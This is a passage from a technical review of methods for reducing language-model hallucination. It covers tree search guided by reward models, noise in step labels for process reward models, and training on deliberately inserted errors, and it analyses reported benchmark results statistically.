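Taken literally, the search formulas would steer the writer model towards hallucination, because they favor high values and higher grades mean more hallucination. UCT picks the sentence with the highest score, the final answer follows the path with the highest values, and the search stops early when a finished answer's score is at or above a threshold.

The program almost certainly reverses the scale somewhere. In the unicorn example, the search continues from the sentences with low grades, and accuracy wouldn't have risen if it had continued from those with high grades. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they reverse the scale, and the method makes a difference. For example, 6 − grade gives values from 1 to 5, while (5 − grade) / 4 gives values from 0 to 1.

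HaluSearch sets the weight of the exploration bonus to 0.4. A sentence with one visit, under a parent with 20, gets a bonus of 0.4 × √(ln 20) ≈ 0.69. That is 17% of the range of values on the first scale and 69% on the second, so a search using the second scale would spend much more of its effort on rarely visited sentences. Anyone reproducing the results would have to guess which scale to use.

### The search with GPT-4 as scorer

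Cheng and colleagues compared the search with several simpler methods on three English and three Chinese datasets. With step-by-step prompting, the model reasons before it answers. The majority vote takes the most common of 20 answers, and best-of-N takes the answer that GPT-4 scores highest out of 20. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Writer model and method | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | HalluQA | Chinese SimpleQA | ChineseFactEval |
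|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct answer | 35.60 | 24.50 | 3.00 | 8.25 | 15.50 | 29.60 |
| Llama, step-by-step prompt | 36.80 | 33.50 | 4.00 | 6.80 | 19.50 | 32.00 |
| Llama, majority vote | 35.00 | 39.00 | 6.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 | 36.00 |
| Llama, best-of-N | 37.80 | 43.50 | 5.50 | 12.62 | 29.00 | 35.60 |
| Llama, tree search | 45.40 | 47.50 | 8.50 | 16.50 | 30.50 | 40.80 |
| Qwen2, direct answer | 34.00 | 26.50 | 5.50 | 32.04 | 28.50 | 56.00 |
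| Qwen2, step-by-step prompt | 35.60 | 38.00 | 4.50 | 33.50 | 29.00 | 54.40 |
| Qwen2, majority vote | 37.20 | 36.00 | 4.00 | 32.52 | 30.50 | 59.20 |
| Qwen2, best-of-N | 39.00 | 37.50 | 6.00 | 35.44 | 35.00 | 64.00 |
| Qwen2, tree search | 43.69 | 45.07 | 12.50 | 43.69 | 36.00 | 70.40 |

Tree search came first in all 12 comparisons, beating best-of-N by 1.0 to 8.25 points, or about five on average. Two other methods did less well. Asking Llama to criticise and rewrite its own answers lowered its accuracy on HaluEval-QA to 28.20%. A method that shifts the model's internal activations towards truthfulness, tuned on TruthfulQA, raised Llama's score on that dataset to 37.50% but didn't help on the other two English datasets.

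Some of these leads are too small to mean much individually. Cheng and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets, but the percentages suggest 500 questions for HaluEval-QA, 200 each for TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, and 206 for HalluQA. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of Llama's 47.5% on TruthfulQA is 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5 points, so a gap needs to be around 10 points before it is unlikely to be chance. Llama's lead over best-of-N on TruthfulQA is 4 points, or eight questions. Its 7.6-point lead on HaluEval-QA is more convincing, because the standard error of that difference is only 3.1 points. These standard errors assume that the two sets of answers are independent, and a question-by-question comparison would probably detect smaller differences. The lead in all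 12 comparisons also makes it unlikely that the overall advantage is luck.

A few scores don't fit those test sizes. Qwen2's 43.69% on HaluEval-QA can't come from 500 questions. It is identical to the score on HalluQA, where it corresponds to 90 correct answers out of 206, so it may be a copying error. Qwen2's 45.07% on TruthfulQA can't come from 200 questions either, so that run may have left out some questions.

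### Was it the tree or the extra samples?

The search had a large advantage in computation. It sampled 10 candidate sentences at each expansion, ran five rollouts from each, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds:

10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 rollouts per question

Best-of-N chose from 20 answers. If the writer model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 20 independent answers have an 18% chance of including a correct one, while 1,000 would almost certainly include one. A good scorer could then pick it out without tree search. Cheng and colleagues didn't test best-of-N with 1,000 samples, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from searching step by step.

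Llama's accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose with more candidate sentences per step (up to 50) and with more rounds (up to 30), although each increase helped less. With a weaker scorer, more search could lower accuracy, because a larger pool gives the scorer more chances to overrate a wrong answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* warns that an imperfect reward can make accuracy fall as the number of rollouts grows.

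One experiment suggests that tree search may produce only modestly better training data than plain sampling, though it trained writer models rather than reward models and measured general preference rather than hallucination. Chan and colleagues trained one writer model on 78,000 answers found by MCTS and another on the same number of answers chosen by best-of-N. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the MCTS model won 25.03% of the time and the best-of-N model 20.49%. Adjusting for answer length changed the scores to 23.05% and 21.93%, so much of the lead seems to come from longer answers.

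### Replacing GPT-4 with a trained reward model

The second set of experiments used the same search with a different scorer. The trained reward models either gave a grade directly or wrote a critique first, while GPT-4 gave only a grade.

| Writer model and scorer | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPT-4 | 45.40 | 47.50 | 8.50 |
| Llama, trained, grade only | 42.60 | 45.50 | 7.50 |
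| Llama, trained, critique then grade | 46.20 | 50.00 | 7.85 |
| Qwen2, GPT-4 | 43.69 | 45.07 | 12.50 |
| Qwen2, trained, grade only | 40.40 | 40.00 | 6.50 |
| Qwen2, trained, critique then grade | 42.80 | 50.50 | 8.50 |

Writing a critique first helped in all six comparisons, even though the critique models had fewer training examples. Most of the gains were small. The largest, 10.5 points for Qwen2 on TruthfulQA, was a little more than twice its standard error. The critiques require extra computation because the reward model has to write one for each of up to 1,000 rollouts.

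On TruthfulQA, the critique models scored higher than GPT-4, by 2.5 points (five questions) with Llama and 5.4 points with Qwen2. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance, so it is safer to conclude that the trained models roughly matched GPT-4 on this dataset. The final version of the paper, from July 2025, has the same results as the January version, but Cheng and colleagues no longer describe GPT-4's scores as an upper bound.

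A small model might match GPT-4 here for at least two reasons. It could write out its reasoning, while GPT-4 had to give a grade immediately, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 with critiques. The trained model also learned from grades that GPT-4 had given when it could see the correct answer, whereas GPT-4 had to grade without the answer during the search.

Training on questions from TruthfulQA may also have helped, since 500 of its 817 questions went into the training data. Many of its questions have a popular answer that is wrong. A reward model could learn to give low scores to answers that sound like popular beliefs, even without having the facts needed to judge them. This would work on the remaining TruthfulQA questions but not on most other questions.

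SimpleQA is a better test of whether the training transfers, because none of its questions were in the training data. Qwen2 answered 25 of 200 questions correctly (12.5%) with GPT-4, 13 (6.5%) with the grade-only model, 17 (8.5%) with the critique model, and 11 (5.5%) when it answered directly, without search. The drop from 25 to 13 is about twice its standard error, but the drop from 25 to 17 could easily be chance. With Llama, the trained models were within about one point of GPT-4, but all the scores were so low that there was little room for a difference.

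GPT-4 also judged whether the final answers were correct, which could favor reward models trained on its grades. Giving it the reference answers reduces this problem. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini in the same way to grade short factual answers, and human annotators disagreed with only 2 of the 300 verdicts they checked. Correct answers to TruthfulQA questions are often longer explanations, which are probably harder to grade.

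### Why a search can't supply missing facts

The weak results on SimpleQA fit a more general limit. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on recalling facts without outside sources and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers.

They also proved a bound that covers repeated sampling as well as long reasoning. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model, and R the final answer that some procedure reaches by querying M as often as it likes. Then

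I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The procedure can't end up with more information about the answer than the model already contained. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of being wrong is at least

1 − ( I(A; M) + log 2 ) / log m

Suppose there are 1,024 possible answers, so log m is 10 bits and log 2 is 1 bit. If the model contains two bits of information about the right answer, any procedure will be wrong at least 70% of the time, even with 1,000 rollouts.

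When GPT-4 guides the search, it adds its own knowledge, so the bound on the writer model doesn't apply. HaluSearch's trained reward models start from the same model as the writer. Their training adds information about 1,500 questions from other datasets, which is unlikely to help with an obscure fact in SimpleQA. The bound is therefore a plausible explanation for Qwen2's drop, but 200 questions are too few to confirm it.

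The bound matters less when the model has learned a fact but fails to use it. Cheng and colleagues built HaluSearch for such cases. TruthfulQA probably contains many of them, because a model can repeat a popular myth even if it has also learned the correction. This may be why the search raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 20 points over direct answers.

The search needs an outside source to supply missing facts. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5-mini look up documents, more computation raised its accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without documents, accuracy stayed the same and false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) builds such lookups into the tree. At each step, the program can continue the answer or, if the text so far seems uncertain, retrieve more documents. A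 test of whether one text implies another guides the search, which makes it less dependent on the writer model's stored information.

### Saving time

HaluSearch also uses a switch model to determine when to run the search, and it answers easy questions directly. During a search, the program writes one candidate for the next sentence where the risk of hallucination seems low and samples several where it seems high.

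On HaluEval-QA, this switch roughly halved the average time per question at the most economical setting, from 53.3 to 25.4 seconds, but accuracy fell from 42.6% to 37.6%. Cheng and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The 42.6% figure matches Llama's result with the grade-only reward model, and Llama scored 35.6% when it answered directly. If both accuracy figures are for Llama, the switch lost five of the seven points that the search had gained.

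### Accuracy is not detection

All of these results measure the accuracy of final answers. A wrong answer could be a fabrication, a refusal or a reply too vague to count as correct, and each has different implications for hallucination. When Qwen2's accuracy on SimpleQA rises from 5.5% to 12.5%, the remaining 87.5% of answers could be any mixture of the three.

Hallucination rate and accuracy can change separately. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over 15 answers reduced o3-mini's false answers by about five points but left its accuracy unchanged. On SimpleQA, when the vote avoided a false answer, the result was an abstention about 80% of the time instead of a correct answer. They recommend reporting accuracy, hallucination and abstention together.

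Accuracy is also a poor measure of the reward model itself. A reward model can guide a search just by ranking answers well, but that isn't enough to flag errors for a reader. Cheng and colleagues could have tested how well it detects errors by holding back some graded answers and measuring precision and recall, preferably against human labels. Testing how well it scores steps would also require the position of each error, which GPT-4's grades for whole answers don't include.

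*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) tests its reward model both by using it to guide image descriptions and by running it directly on AMBER HalDet and MHal-Detect, two benchmarks for classifying text as hallucinated or not. HaluSearch has no equivalent result and does not seem to have been independently replicated. Later papers do cite it, including *PATS* (2025), which is about switching between modes of thinking, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026).

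The balanced training data are another reason to test detection directly. Grades 4 and 5 make up about 40% of HaluSearch's training examples, but a good writer model might hallucinate in only 5% of its answers. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 400 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it raises 320 correct flags and 60 false ones, a precision of 84%. If only 50 are hallucinated, it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, and precision falls to 30%.

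## How often are labels from search wrong, and can they be repaired?

Labels from search go wrong for two reasons. First, a program estimates each step's value from a few rollouts, so luck can make one step look better than another. More rollouts reduce these errors. Second, even an exact value can mislead, because it measures how well the writer model finishes from a step and not whether the step is true, which more rollouts can't fix.

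Wrong labels are common, at least in mathematics, where most of the evidence comes from. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a judge model. The labels agreed on where the first error was in only about 40% of the solutions, so at least one label must be wrong in each of the rest.

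### Errors from luck

Suppose the writer model finishes correctly half the time from either of two sibling steps. The steps are equally good, so a program should not store them as a preference pair. But if the program runs eight rollouts from each step and uses Tree-PLV's margin of 0.375, it stores a false pair whenever the success counts differ by three or more.

At even odds, failures are as likely as successes, so X + (8 − Y) behaves like the number of heads in 16 coin tosses. The counts differ by at least three when that number is 11 or more, or 5 or less. If C(16, k) is the number of ways to get k heads, the chance is

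P = 2 × [ C(16, 0) + C(16, 1) + … + C(16, 5) ] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 6,885 / 65,536 ≈ 0.21

The same calculation gives the effect of more rollouts. The last column shows how often the program misses the difference between a step with a true value of 0.75 and one with a true value of 0.25.

| Rollouts per step | Equal steps stored as a pair | Real difference missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21% | 19% |
| 16 | 5% | 15% |
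| 32 | 0.4% | 10% |

The share of false pairs in the finished data also depends on how often siblings really differ. Suppose that 80 of 100 comparisons are between equal steps and 20 are between steps worth 0.75 and 0.25. With eight rollouts, the program stores about 17 false pairs and 16 real ones, so about half of the pairs are false. With 16 rollouts, it stores about 4 false pairs and 17 real ones but uses twice the compute.

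Comparing more siblings makes false pairs more likely. With three equally good siblings and eight rollouts each, there is a 42% chance that at least one of the three possible pairs passes the margin. The risk also varies with the question. If the model succeeds 90% of the time from each of two steps, the pair passes the margin only about 4% of the time. False pairs are therefore most common on questions that the model gets right about half the time.

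A reward model can tolerate quite a lot of this noise. If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, and the pairs are otherwise clear-cut, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the better text outscores the worse one by

ln [ (1 − ε) / ε ]

The gap shrinks to about 1.4 with 20% of labels reversed and about 0.4 with 40%, but the order stays right until half the labels are wrong. He et al. likewise argue that ranking steps tolerates noise better than predicting a label for each step, and PRM+ handles noisy step values by adding a more stable second target. None of this helps if the errors are systematic. If the search usually labels a certain kind of false sentence as the better one in a pair, the reward model learns to score that kind higher, and more data only reinforces the error.

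### When an accurate value gives the wrong label

Take the question about Buddy Rich's home state again, with two possible next sentences:

- "Rich was born in Brooklyn, like Frank Sinatra."
- "Rich died in Los Angeles in 1987."

The Brooklyn sentence is false, because Sinatra was born in Hoboken, New Jersey. But nearly every rollout from it will end with the answer New York, so its value will be close to 1. The Los Angeles sentence is true, but a writer model that has little information about Rich may answer California, which would give the sentence a low value. The program would then store the false sentence as the better one, and increasing the number of rollouts from eight to 800 would not change the label.

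Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describe this as confusing a process reward model, which should evaluate whether the current step is correct, with a value model, which predicts whether the solution will end well. Training on rollout labels teaches the reward model to predict the outcome instead of evaluating the step.

To see how much this matters, they used *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, instead of the usual precision and recall. The first is how often a model finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and the second is how often it recognizes that a correct solution has no errors.

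### Rollouts, judges and people compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. For their own rollout labels, a model completed each of 860,000 solutions eight times from every step. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, assessed each step of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K. The table gives F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad level. It also gives the share of correct answers when each trained model chose the best of eight on seven sets of mathematics and science questions.

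| Source of labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, own data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

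The two middle rows differ only in their labels, so they give the cleanest comparison. The model trained on rollout labels scored 13 points higher on the easiest problems, but the one trained on the judge's labels had about twice the F1 on the two hardest sets. The model trained on human labels did best overall with the least data. Its labels covered different solutions, so they may not explain its whole lead, but they all came from MATH problems and it still did best on the harder sets.

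On Omni-MATH, the model trained on the team's own rollouts passed only 54.4% of sound solutions, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. Despite flagging so many solutions, it found the first error in only 12.1% of the flawed ones. One likely reason is that rollouts on hard questions often fail even after a correct step, so the training labels mark correct steps as wrong.

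The opposite fault shows up in solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on human labels. These solutions are the mathematical equivalent of the sentence about Sinatra, and the most important cases for a hallucination detector to catch.

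Best-of-8 accuracy doesn't show any of this. The model trained on the team's own rollout labels scored highest and the one trained on human labels scored lower, but the differences were small, and majority vote beat all four models at 66.2%. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, which is also what rollout labels predict. Four public process reward models seemed to grade the final answer more than the reasoning, since each gave its lowest score to the last step in over 40% of responses.

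### Keeping only the labels that agree

The team's own remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which removed about 60% of the data. The model trained on what remained did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. At this scale, adding rollouts to the judge reduced the amount of training data needed but didn't improve accuracy, and labeling took more compute.

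In a larger test, the filter cut three million examples to 1.5 million. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well as labels graded by the share of successful rollouts before filtering, but clearly better afterwards. The best rule for assigning them counted a step as correct if at least one of its eight rollouts reached the right answer.

That rule protects correct steps on hard problems. If the model succeeds 25% of the time from a correct step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.75⁸, so the rule rejects the step only 10% of the time. But if the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the rule accepts that step with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The judge has to catch the wrong steps that the rule accepts, including the sentence about Sinatra, which passes almost every time.

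The finished 7B model reached an F1 of 73.5, and a 72B version reached 78.3. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the 7B model found the error 56.0% of the time. Its best-of-8 accuracy was 67.6%, slightly better than a majority vote. Filtering can't explain all of the gain over the earlier models, because the team also expanded the data.

### GroundedPRM: checking each step with a tool

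Two fallible sources can agree and still both be wrong. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead checks steps with Wolfram Alpha, a tool that solves equations. It runs MCTS on problems from MATH, sampling three next steps at each expansion, and converts each step of a rollout into a Wolfram Alpha query. For example, if a step derives x = 14 from x + y = 20 and 60x − 30y = 660, the tool solves the equations and returns x = 14 and y = 6, so the step passes.

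The program gives a step v = +1 if it passes and −1 if it fails, and gives the final answer F = +1 or −1 in the same way. Leaving out some weights on individual steps, the value of a step is

Q = v + (average v of the later steps) + β × F

where β sets how much the final answer counts. The reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learns from about 40,000 examples to write an explanation and a yes-or-no label for each step.

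GroundedPRM reached an average F1 of 39.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for a Math-Shepherd model trained on 445,000 examples. Zhang, Wu and colleagues took the other models' scores from the Alibaba team's paper but left out that team's filtered 7B model, which scored 73.5. The comparison with human labels is more informative because it uses the same base model and the same number of examples. With 10,000 examples, GroundedPRM scored 35.0, compared with 25.9 for the model trained on human labels. With 40,000, the gap narrowed to 39.7 versus 39.0.

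Training on the tool's verdicts without the final answers lowered F1 to 35.0. According to the researchers, the tool catches arithmetic slips but often misses deeper logical errors. Training only on final answers gave an F1 of 1.7, so far below other models trained on outcomes that label noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may have given almost every solution the same verdict, which would reduce F1 on this benchmark to nearly zero.

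Combining the signals can also bring back the problem the tool was meant to solve. A false step has v = −1. If every later step passes and the final answer is right, the false step's combined reward is −1 + 1 + β = β, which is positive. Zhang, Wu and colleagues say the training labels are the sign of the combined reward, so such a step could count as correct. Elsewhere they say they label each step by the tool's verdict, so it is unclear how often this happened.

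### ScalePRM: more checks instead of reference answers

*ScalePRM* labels steps with a judge model instead of rollouts or reference answers. A 14B model writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32B judge critiques every solution 16 times. The method takes the majority verdict on each step, then picks one critique that matches the majority on every step. A 14B reward model trains on about 63,000 of these examples.

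| How the judge labelled the training data | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 |
| One check, with the reference answer | 66.4 |
| 16 checks, majority vote on each step | 67.5 |

Surprisingly, 16 checks without the reference answer slightly outperformed one check with it. The researchers' explanation is that a judge given the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and reject sound ones when it doesn't. If so, reference answers can distort a judge's labels much as they distort rollouts.

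The researchers also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the synthetic labels. A single check by the judge matched their labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote matched on 89%. If each check were independently right 76% of the time, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the judge repeats many of its mistakes, and more votes from the same judge would not remove those.

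Voting also worked with a weaker judge, a 14B model, raising F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. The gain may not carry over to factual claims, though, because a judge can recalculate a sum from scratch on each attempt but can't work out Sinatra's birthplace that way.

### Learning without step labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dispense with labels altogether. They insert a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a suspected error, put a minus sign after the suspected step, and measure how likely a language model finds those signs. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of plus and minus after a step, the score for a first error at step j is

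S(j) = ln p⁻ⱼ + Σ ln p⁺ₜ, for every step t before j

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 to a plus sign at steps 1, 2 and 3. The best guess is an error at step 2, which scores ln 0.9 + ln 0.6 ≈ −0.62, compared with ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.7 ≈ −1.38 for no error.

The program scores several solutions together, so that each one serves as context for the next. It then trains a reward model to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. This score can become very high when every solution is given the same error position, regardless of where the errors really are, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

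Their model used solutions from PRM800K with the human labels removed. It located the first error in a solution up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when judging each solution separately. When choosing among 256 answers from a small Llama model, it beat a majority vote by up to 6.9 points.

The method could in principle score factual claims, and the paper illustrates the idea with a sentence about Albert Einstein's prizes. But the score measures how well a claim fits what the model learned in its original training, so a popular myth could score highly.

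TIPS, introduced in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), needs only one label per solution, for whether the solution is right. A model writes a critique, a verdict on each step, and a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise, so the step verdicts are not rewarded directly. Training is meant to favor critiques that find the real error, because they should reach the right overall verdict more often.

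With 3,200 labelled solutions, this raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The critique seems to be essential. When another version of the model had to give its verdicts without one, training raised F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with critiques. Getting better at locating errors again did little to help the model choose answers. Its best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

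Fan, Cong and colleagues also proved when the method should work. Let Z be the critique, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has extracted from the solution before it writes anything. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the critique carries about which steps are correct. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the critique. H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty from wrong overall verdicts, where Pₑ is how often they are wrong. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step label were known.

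In mathematics the last term is small, because a solution with only valid steps nearly always ends correctly. If the outcome starts with one bit of uncertainty, 10% of verdicts are wrong, and the last term is 0.1, then the critique must carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the last term is 0.6 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the critique carries any information about the steps.

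Results on tasks where a model uses tools fit this account. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, TIPS made two models 0.8 points better at locating the first error and a third 3.2 points worse. Fan, Cong and colleagues point out that models often fail such tasks because they never looked something up, which leaves no clearly wrong step to find. Training can also go wrong in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall verdicts kept improving while its verdicts on individual steps got worse, probably because it had found a shortcut.

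### Which repairs depend on mathematics?

None of these repairs has been shown to work for labels on factual sentences. The scores in the table come from different base models and amounts of data, so they can't be used to rank the sources of labels.

| Method | Source of labels | ProcessBench result | What a factual version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter, 7B | Rollouts and a judge | 73.5 | Known answers, and a judge that knows the facts |
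| GroundedPRM, 7B | Wolfram Alpha and final answers | 39.7 | A fact checker nearly as dependable as a calculator |
| ScalePRM, 14B | Majority vote of 16 checks | 67.5 | Checks that don't all repeat the same false belief |
| Unsupervised, 14B | The model's own probabilities | Up to 15 points above its own judge | A model that doesn't find common myths plausible |
| TIPS, 4B | Right or wrong, per solution | 85.2 | Labels that depend on every sentence |

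GroundedPRM depends most heavily on mathematics. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a program that retrieves documents could replace Wolfram Alpha, but they didn't test one. Claim checkers are much less reliable than calculators, as the false alarms in the cardiology project showed.

TIPS might carry over better than its HotpotQA results suggest if the label for each answer recorded whether the answer contained any false statement. The step labels would then determine the answer's label completely, and the last term in the bound would be zero. Whether an answer names the right state, by contrast, is weak evidence about whether its other sentences are true. HARPO's ablation comes close to testing the proposed label. Rewarding only the overall verdict, and not the location of the hallucination, reduced the model's overlap with the marked passages by just six points. So a label for the whole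 answer may partly teach a model where the error is, although somebody still has to check every sentence to produce that label.

### How clean do the data have to be?

Filtering doesn't always help. To train Mix-GRM, Zhang and colleagues kept synthetic critiques even when their verdicts contradicted the human label. They report that training on all of them worked better than filtering aggressively, but give no figures. These critiques compared whole answers, and the model later went through reinforcement learning against the correct labels, which may have corrected some of the errors they introduced. Selection did help when the researchers merged criteria from four critiques, where keeping the ten most frequent gave better results than keeping them all.

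More factuality pairs don't always help, as the FLAME experiments showed in 2024. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found that pairs built from randomly selected trivia questions were less effective than pairs built around individual facts from the model's general preference data. The trivia pairs helped more with short answers than with longer passages.

Labels from people can be wrong too. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program for finding suspicious labels, on five public preference datasets.

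| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures are estimates of noise, not counts of confirmed mistakes. The datasets record general preferences, on which reasonable people can disagree, so a flagged label may only mean that the choice was hard to predict. Still, the figures show that human labels for general quality are a poor standard for how clean search data should be.

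Pan and colleagues propose a training method that sets aside examples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts. For hallucination data, this could remove correctly labeled examples. For instance, "Rich was born in New York" and "Rich was born in Chicago" are very similar but should have opposite labels.

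## Do models trained on deliberately written errors recognise natural ones?

The main alternative to finding errors by search is to write them deliberately. A program adds a mistake to a sound answer, or removes the mistakes from a flawed one, and the two versions form a preference pair. Models trained on these pairs recognise natural errors to some extent, but they usually do better on constructed ones. In the most informative test on real text so far, a detector found every known error but raised about 13 false alarms for each real one.

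Constructed errors avoid most of the labelling problems of search. A program that changes "New York" to "Chicago" in a correct biography of Buddy Rich can label the changed sentence as false without running any rollouts. It can also produce many examples of a rare mistake. If a writer model makes a certain error in 1% of its answers, sampling produces about one case per 100 answers, and that case still has to be identified. But the program determines which errors appear, so the model in training may learn patterns in the program's edits instead of learning to spot false statements.

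### Writing errors out

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes an early version of the rewriting approach. GPT-4 answered a prompt and then listed any hallucinations in its answer. If it found some, it rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times. Once a rewrite passed the check, OpenAI added the original and the rewrite to the reward model's training data as a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better.

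The worse text in each pair contains natural errors, because GPT-4 made them unprompted, and only the better text is constructed. This is an advantage, but the reward model can only learn from these pairs about errors that GPT-4 notices when asked. If GPT-4 has learned a false birth year, it will repeat that year in the rewrite. Rewrites may also be shorter or more cautious than the originals, and a reward model could learn to prefer that style.

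OpenAI reported that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA to about 60%, from about 30% for an earlier version of the model. This doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed, because OpenAI used it for answers that have to stick to a given source, while TruthfulQA tests general knowledge. For general-knowledge errors, OpenAI collected natural examples from ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false.

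### Writing errors in

FG-PRM works in the opposite direction. Li, Du and Luo (2024), in *Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Language Model Mathematical Reasoning*, started from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had Llama3-70B insert six types of error:

- context inconsistency, which contradicts information in the question
- instruction inconsistency, which departs from what the user asked for
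- logical inconsistency, which contradicts an earlier step
- logical error, such as a wrong calculation
- factual inconsistency, which contradicts a known fact
- fabrication, which states something nobody can verify

Llama3-70B first checks whether a step could contain a given type of error. A step that only adds two numbers, for example, has no real-world fact to get wrong. The model then writes a false version of the step, guided by instructions and two examples. This produced 12,000 training examples from 700 GSM8K problems and another 12,000 from 700 MATH problems. Li and colleagues trained a separate process reward model for each of the six error types and ranked whole solutions by the sum of the six scores.

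They also tested the models on natural errors. ChatGPT solved problems from MATH, and three graduate students labelled its mistakes by type, agreeing 79% of the time. The table gives F1 scores for FG-PRM and for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) prompted to detect the mistakes.

| Error type | Constructed: FG-PRM | Constructed: ChatGPT | Natural: FG-PRM | Natural: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
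| Logical inconsistency | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Logical error | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Fabrication | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

FG-PRM's average was barely lower on natural errors than on constructed ones, so what it learned did transfer, though it hadn't learned very much. It beat ChatGPT on four types of constructed error but was visibly ahead on only two types of natural error. Its largest drop was on fabrication, the type closest to hallucination in the everyday sense. Li and colleagues attribute its weakness on facts to its smaller size and more limited knowledge, and training on constructed errors does little about either.

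One of their own examples suggests how narrow the learning can be. The problem asks for the surface area of a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11. FG-PRM correctly gives a very low score, 0.07, to a step that misuses an earlier formula. But it gives 0.87 to the step before, which works out 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70. (The 74 could be a typing error in the paper, in which case FG-PRM did nothing wrong.)

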